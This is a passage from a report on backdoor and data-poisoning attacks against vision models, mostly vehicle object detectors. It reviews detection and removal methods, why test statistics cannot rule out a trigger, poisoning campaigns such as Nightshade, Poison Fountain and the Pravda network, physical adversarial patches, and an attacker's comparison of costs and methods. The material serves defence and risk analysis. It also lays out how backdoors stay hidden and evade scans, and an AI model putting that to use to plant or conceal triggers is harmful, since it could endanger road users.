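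DistScan caught 204 of the 216 backdoored detectors, and in each setting it wrongly flagged at most one of 18 clean ones. Its average accuracy was 97.0%. In a wider test with 360 more models, which included BadDet's attacks and other detector designs, DistScan scored a backdoored model higher than a clean one 87% of the time on average, compared with 58% for ODSCAN and 50% for guessing.

The 97.0% is probably optimistic. Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same models, although they also tested a way to choose it from clean models alone. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, just raising the minimum confidence from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut the accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%. The researchers also kept only backdoors that almost destroyed the object detector's performance when the trigger was present. A weaker backdoor from a few hundred poisoned images might shift the class mix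 too little to detect.

An attacker who controls training could add a penalty that keeps the class mix normal, much as BadDet+ adds one to suppress the true class. Wang and colleagues' list of attacks includes BadDet but not BadDet+. If the attacker is the model's publisher, the developer may also have to rely on the publisher's count of the training labels, which the publisher could alter to match the model.

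Wang and colleagues tested DistScan only on camera models. LiDAR detectors also propose candidate boxes, but for a detector that recognises only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, DistScan would have three class shares to compare, instead of the 20 or 80 in these tests.

Defences designed for convolutional networks, the older type of image model, are much less effective on vision transformers, the design behind backbones such as DINOv3. Karayalçin and colleagues propose a check for vision transformers that uses only the model's weights. It works for some faint triggers that alter the whole picture, such as a slight warping.

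### Checking inputs at run time

The deployed system can also check each picture for a trigger. TRACE, a 2025 method for detectors, changes the background around an object and measures how much the detector's confidence varies. If it hardly changes, the object may carry a trigger, because a trigger tends to control the output whatever surrounds it. Dunnett and colleagues point out that TRACE needs separate searches for relabelled and hidden objects, and that each search runs the detector several times per picture. They consider this too slow to use on every input.

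Zhang and colleagues designed a faster check for vision-language models, called CleanSight. For each word it writes, a vision-language model gives every part of the picture and the question a weight, called attention. In its middle layers, a model normally gives the picture much less attention than the text. In backdoored models, the trigger drew attention away from the question and towards its own part of the picture. When the researchers spread the attention evenly over the picture, the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger was still there.

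CleanSight computes the ratio of the model's attention on the picture to its attention on the question, and compares it with the ratios for a small set of clean examples. If the ratio is abnormal, CleanSight hides the parts of the picture that attract the most attention and lets the model continue. Zhang and colleagues report that this works better than blurring or otherwise altering the pixels and does little harm to normal answers.

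They suggest setting the alarm threshold so that 99% of clean examples fall below it. On a vehicle that processes ten images a second, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 360 false alarms an hour. Each would hide the most salient part of the scene, which might be a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 1,500 of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples, far more than an outsider could normally supply. They also assume that the attacker can alter only the parts of the model that users fine-tune, because a developer would notice changes to a published backbone by comparing its files with the official release. That comparison would not reveal a backdoor that came from poisoned web images, because the official release would already contain it. It is unclear whether such a backdoor would draw attention in the same way.

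Karayalçin and colleagues note that earlier attention-based checks for vision transformers worked well only against patches, and that other researchers have already built attacks to evade them.

### Retraining on trusted data

Ordinary training on clean data weakened most of the backdoors that researchers tried to pass from a backbone to a detector. A backdoor trained into the detector itself can be harder to remove. In the paper that introduced BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned traffic-sign detectors on random sets of 50 or 100 clean images, with ten sets of each size. In most cases, the detectors still missed more than 40% of the signs carrying the trigger. A variant of fine-tuning designed to remove backdoors from classifiers did not solve the problem either.

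Their later work on mitigation uses adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the detector on something closer to the trigger. For each clean image, the software picks an object that the detector already finds reliably and computes a small change to the pixels inside the object's box that pushes the detector towards mislabelling or missing it. The change tends to exploit the backdoor, because the backdoor makes such errors easy to cause. The developer then trains the detector to recognise the object despite the change.

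The extra training term for the altered object is

softplus(τ − s_true) + softplus(s_wrong − τ),

where softplus(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ), τ is the score at which the detector reports an object, s_true is the score of the correct class and s_wrong is the highest score of any other class. The first part shrinks as the correct class rises above the reporting threshold, and the second shrinks as the wrong classes fall below it.

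Dunnett and colleagues tested the method on FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO detectors with BadDet and BadDet+ backdoors. They compared it with plain fine-tuning, the variant for classifiers, pruning, and pruning followed by fine-tuning. Pruning removes the parts of a network that the backdoor seems to depend on. The table gives the median attack success rate after each treatment.

| Dataset | Clean images used | Best older method, all attacks | New method, all attacks | New method, relabelling | New method, disappearance |
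|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, everyday photographs | 500 | 94.5% | 16.3% | 12.6% | 37.9% |
| Mapillary traffic signs | 100 | 65.3% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 25.1% |

The overall figures overstate how well the method works against disappearance, the most dangerous attack. The median mostly reflects relabelling, because the tests included two relabelling attacks and only one disappearance attack. Under the disappearance attack, a quarter to more than a third of triggered objects still vanished. On traffic signs, the extra training term raised that share from 13.8% to 25.1%. Dunnett and colleagues recommend including the term anyway, because a developer usually doesn't know which kind of attack to expect.

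The treatment lowered the detector's score on clean images by up to a tenth of its original value. With a quarter as many clean images, the median success rate for all attacks rose to 26.9% on Pascal VOC and 10.8% on traffic signs. The treatment does not address triggers that make a detector report nonexistent objects. BadDet+ poisons far more images than an outsider could, so these results don't show how well the treatment removes a backdoor that came from a few hundred samples. Such a backdoor might be weaker and easier to remove.

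Pruning methods mostly assume the structure of convolutional networks and are hard to apply to transformers. Karayalçin and colleagues removed backdoors from transformer classifiers more precisely. They ran the same images through a model with and without the trigger and averaged the difference in its internal values. After scaling this average to a direction r of length one, they removed that direction from the weights W:

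W_new = W − r rᵀ W.

Repair reduced average attack success across 33 models from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The repaired models classified only 64.7% of triggered images correctly, perhaps partly because the trigger distorts the picture. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 1%. The averages exclude models whose backdoors worked less than 90% of the time before repair.

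Karayalçin and colleagues don't present this as a defence, because it requires knowing the trigger. But a developer whose screening found poisoned samples may know it, and could then try the same calculation on a model already in use.

The developer can also delete every sample from the source of the poisoned ones, such as a web domain, vehicle or labelling account. This works only if the developer recorded where each sample came from. Deleting the samples doesn't change a model already trained on them. If the backbone was trained on them, someone has to retrain it and then every model built on it. A company that uses another firm's backbone can't retrain it, though it could switch to a different one.

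### Why test results can't rule out a trigger

If a detector makes no dangerous error on three million independently chosen test scenes, its true error rate is below one in a million with 95% confidence. This holds only for scenes that occur as they did in the test. Let p be the share of scenes that contain the trigger, e the error rate without it and a the error rate with it. The overall error rate is

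(1 − p)e + pa.

If no test scene contains the trigger, p is zero and the test measures only e. The result is the same whether a is 0% or 100%, and a larger test set only makes the estimate of e more precise.

Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of ordinary stop signs and 90% of those with a certain sticker. In a test with no stickered signs, it will miss about 0.1%, whether the test has a thousand images or a billion. If an attacker then puts the sticker on one in twenty signs along a route, the detector will miss about 4.6% of the signs there. The attacker chooses what share of signs carry the sticker, and can do so after the test is over.

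Pallakonda and colleagues found the same with text agents. Poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model had average scores on 18 standard benchmarks between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original's, but they ran the attacker's command on nearly every triggered request.

Large tests are more useful for finding triggers that occur naturally, such as a person under an umbrella, if the developer scores each type of scene separately. Developers can also add stickers, cones and other likely triggers to test scenes, but a good result with one sticker is weak evidence that the model will handle a different one correctly.

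Safety arguments often multiply small failure probabilities, assuming that failures are independent. With a backdoor, every vehicle running the same model could fail at the same sign. A second camera would not help if the same model processed its images.

Test statistics can support the claim that a model performs well in ordinary conditions, but not the claim that it has no backdoor, so a safety argument has to treat the two separately. To support the claim that there is no backdoor, a developer can offer evidence about where the data came from, how it was screened and which attacks the model scans can detect, but none of this gives a failure rate. Some methods do give mathematical guarantees, but according to Abbasi and colleagues these cover only restricted kinds of trigger, such as small patches.

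Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, developers manage datasets throughout their life cycle and analyse them for shortcomings that could affect safety. They could treat poisoned samples as one such shortcoming and record, for each source, who could have changed the data or its labels before training.

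## Cases outside the laboratory and the attacker's other options

Some artists and activists openly offer poisoned data to AI companies, and researchers accuse a pro-Russian network of trying to influence chatbots through the websites it runs. There seems to be no published measurement of a commercial model going wrong because it was trained on any of this material. Press accounts of the danger still rely on experiments. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, introduces the danger by citing a figure of fewer than 300 poisoned files, close to the 250 documents that worked in the laboratory.

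### Pictures altered by artists

*Nightshade* (2023) describes a tool that changes pictures too slightly for people to notice, but enough that an image generator trained on them learns a false association. For example, a model might confuse dogs with cats (Segre, *Envenenar la IA*). *Nightshade* proposes the tool as a defence for people whose pictures companies scrape without permission. In its experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures gave complete control over what Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest version, drew for one prompt. The damage spread to related ideas, and a moderate number of attacks on separate prompts could stop a model from producing usable pictures for any prompt.

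Artists and others had downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style, almost nine million times by mid-2025, according to the University of Cambridge. Download counts don't measure how many altered pictures reached the web, or how many of those a developer collected and kept. Any poisoning would also be hard to detect from outside, because someone who noticed that a commercial generator drew dogs badly couldn't tell whether the cause was poisoned data or an ordinary weakness.

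Developers can also undo the alteration. Researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio built LightShed, which learns from publicly available altered pictures to recognise and remove the changes. It detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 0.02% of clean pictures, a developer with 400 million would lose only 80,000. LightShed needs examples from each new tool, but *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that developers may not need a specialised remover. An ordinary image-to-image model, which redraws a picture to fit a written instruction, can remove such changes as if they were noise. Redrawing billions of pictures would take a lot of computing, so a large developer would probably look for altered ones first.

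Nightshade breaks the link a model learns between images and words. A backbone such as DINOv3 learns from images alone, so widespread use of Nightshade is weak evidence about the danger to a car's camera model built on such a backbone.

### Bad data for crawlers

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks people who run websites to serve poisoned data to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism wrote that the project could "in theory" do serious harm to the industry if enough sites took part, and repeated a claim by a source of The Register that its members work for large US AI companies. An unaffiliated developer has since written *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for a popular type of forum. By default, the plug-in adds the poisoned pages to robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, so only companies that ignore the file would collect them.

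In this case too, the effect on a trained model is intended but has not been shown. Miscellaneous bad text has no common trigger, so at most it could make a model worse in general, which a developer would probably notice. Participants would be more dangerous if they all served text with the same trigger, because a few hundred sites could then supply as many poisoned documents as the laboratory attacks needed. Their pages would still have to get past the developer's filters.

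TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* makes the same point about filtering, and suggests that systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies are more exposed because they often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. It gives no example of such a system being poisoned.

### Websites that chatbots cite

ExecutiveGov, in an article that advertises a defence conference, reports two studies of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab then found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

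The citations show that the network can affect answers, but not that it has affected training. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and can cite a page that was not in their training data. To test for an effect on training, researchers could turn off search and ask about false claims that appear only on the network's sites. They could also compare a model trained before the sites existed with a later one. ExecutiveGov reports no such test.

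### No confirmed case in a vehicle or robot

There seems to be no confirmed public case of data poisoning in a vehicle, robot or other deployed perception system. Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of none in vehicles in 2024, from the press or from research. ExecutiveGov gives a hypothetical example for military target recognition, in which an enemy manipulates how its vehicles look in the training images. The closest to a real case in a vision model may be the backdoor that Huang and colleagues found in a popular OpenCLIP model, though nobody seems to have planted it.

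This absence is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A backdoor causes no accident until somebody shows the model the trigger, and then the accident looks like any other model error. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that police often stop once they have filed a report, that few crash investigators have training in automated driving, and that manufacturers hold much of the data. An investigator who established that a car had missed a stop sign would still need the model, its training data and some idea of the trigger to tell a backdoor from an ordinary miss. The one search of LAION-400M for swapped images could also easily have missed an attack, and deliberately false labels look much like careless ones.

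Suppose each backdoor in a deployed system had a one in ten chance of being discovered and made public. If there were five such backdoors, the chance of hearing about none would be 59%. If there were 50, it would be about 0.5%. The one in ten figure is made up but not unreasonable. If it is right, the lack of public reports is evidence against widespread successful poisoning but hardly any evidence against a few cases.

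There is also little sign of malicious attacks on vehicles by easier means. Fernández Llorca and colleagues rate threats on a four-level scale, where the highest level is a reported vulnerability affecting a vehicle on the road. In their list of attacks on finished models, the only entries at that level are incidents that were, or probably were, accidental. Since researchers have shown many times that such attacks can work, the lack of malicious cases may be due more to how few people want to make cars crash than to how hard it is.

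### Fooling a car without poisoning it

Anyone who wants a car to make a mistake has quicker methods than poisoning. A vandal can cover a stop sign, paint over it or take it down. A more skilled attacker can make an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that fools an unpoisoned model, or interfere with a sensor by shining light at it. None of these methods requires a poisoned sample to get through the developer's data selection and months of training. They also target a finished model that no longer changes, whereas a poisoner has to predict what a model will learn from data that is mostly unknown.

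Gupta and Passerone review many of these attacks. In one, sunlight reflected from a mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. In others, images on electronic displays made cars brake for pedestrians who weren't there, and marks resembling dirt on the road misled a lane-keeping system. AdvRoad, a more recent method, uses posters that blend into the road surface to make camera-based detectors report objects that don't exist. Its inventors tested it physically, and it works on several detectors and in different scenes. Another method lowers the performance of several multi-camera detectors by placing objects near the road instead of on the target vehicle. A single specially shaped object misled seven models for LiDAR and other 3D data.

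Some of these attacks are also hard to notice. Gupta and Passerone describe patches that look harmless by day because they reflect only headlights, and flickering light that people can't see but a camera records as stripes.

Much of this evidence also comes from the laboratory. Several of the tests used research detectors such as YOLOv3, which is years old, and others used a simulator or a scale model. Gupta and Passerone's examples therefore don't show how often the same patches would fool a car on sale in 2026. Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that an attacker usually has no access to a manufacturer's model, and that attacks aimed at one particular wrong answer, such as making a car read "stop" as "yield", transfer less well to models the attacker hasn't seen than attacks where any wrong answer will do. But an attacker whose patch fails can change it and try again the next day.

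### What a backdoor offers instead

The usual reply is that a backdoor can affect every vehicle that runs the model, stays hidden until someone uses it, and can be triggered by an ordinary object that nobody would think to remove. The comparison below is a rough judgement, except for the price of the domains, which comes from Carlini and colleagues' work on expired domains.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Certainty | Reach | Traceability |
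|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defacing or removing a sign | very low | none | high for a car that relies on its camera, lower if it also has a map | vehicles that pass the sign | someone has to visit the place, and the damage is visible |
| Adversarial patch or poster | cheap to print, but needs skill to design | days or weeks | moderate, depending on the vehicle's model | vehicles with a vulnerable model that pass it | the patch is evidence, unless someone removes it |
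| Light or false signals aimed at a sensor | equipment and skill | short, once the equipment exists | depends on distance, weather and aim | usually a few vehicles at a time | the attacker or a device has to be nearby, but may leave nothing behind |
| Backdoor through public data | from $60 a year for 0.01% of LAION-400M in 2022, with later costs unknown | months or years, set by the developer | low, and never measured from start to finish | vehicles with the model, wherever the trigger appears | the person who shows the trigger may look innocent, but domain and upload records may survive |

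Reaching a million cars with a backdoor gives the attacker only a limited advantage, because the backdoor does nothing until the trigger appears in front of a car. Somebody has to put the trigger there, just as somebody has to put up a patch, unless it is something already found on many streets. But a trigger that common will also turn up in the developer's test drives, as the umbrella in the detector experiments probably would. It is therefore difficult to find a trigger that is both widespread and hidden from the developer. An unusual logo that appears on thousands of billboards on a chosen day would come close, but the attacker would have to pay for an advertising campaign.

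A stronger argument for the backdoor is that it can outlast a model update. An adversarial patch exploits a weakness in the current model, which the next version may not share. Poisoned samples stay in the dataset until somebody finds them, so each new model trained on it may learn the same association. This requires the attack to work on the new model too, which nobody has shown for a driving system.

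Testing is much harder for a poisoner than for someone who designs a patch, who can buy a car or download a similar model and find out within days whether the patch works. The poisoner could also buy the car and show it the trigger, but only after waiting for a newly trained model. If the attack failed, the poisoner would not know whether the samples never entered the dataset, were filtered out or had no effect. Starting again could take another year.

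Poisoning makes no sense for an attacker who wants one car to miss one sign. It could suit a patient, well-funded attacker who wants many vehicles to fail together or needs the failure to look like an accident. It could also suit someone who already has access, such as an employee of a labelling firm, because getting access is the main difficulty.

### What governments say

In May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published joint guidance on AI data security with the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and the cyber security centres of Britain and New Zealand. The guidance calls split-view and frontrunning poisoning "viable threats" to anyone who uses web-scale data and describes both as fairly simple to carry out. It also warns about models that others have trained on compromised data, which is how a poisoned backbone would reach a car.

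This seems to contradict NIST, which calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world. But the agencies are mainly describing how bad data gets into a dataset, which is the easy part. Their evidence for this is the paper by Carlini and colleagues, so the guidance doesn't independently confirm the threat. It also states that an attacker could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia" but omits the paper's caveat about limits on editing speed.

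Carlini and colleagues had proposed many of the recommended measures, such as publishing and checking hashes. The guidance also recommends that curators periodically re-check the listed addresses, and that organisations not use web-crawled data if they can't examine it properly. It advises buyers of a model to ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data. Such a certificate is useful, but nobody has confirmed an attack on LAION's lists, so a developer that trained on a poisoned copy could sign one in good faith.

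Two pieces of advice from the Australian Cyber Security Centre would do less against a backdoor. The first is to add clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. The experiments with 250 documents, published five months after the guidance, suggest that adding clean data does little to protect language models. For image models, this is still an open question. The second is to treat abrupt changes in a system's performance as more likely to mean an attack, and gradual ones as probably the result of shifting data. But a backdoor changes nothing that an operator could monitor until the trigger appears.

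The guidance is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and doesn't deal specifically with vehicles. According to ExecutiveGov, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also addresses poisoning and calls for secure and resilient AI in national security and other safety-critical uses.

In the European Union, Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data, and Article 10 sets rules for checking where the data came from, as Segre summarises them. Cars are a partial exception because the detailed requirements for driver assistance and automated driving come through separate legislation under the vehicle rules, according to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who wrote while the Act was still a proposal.
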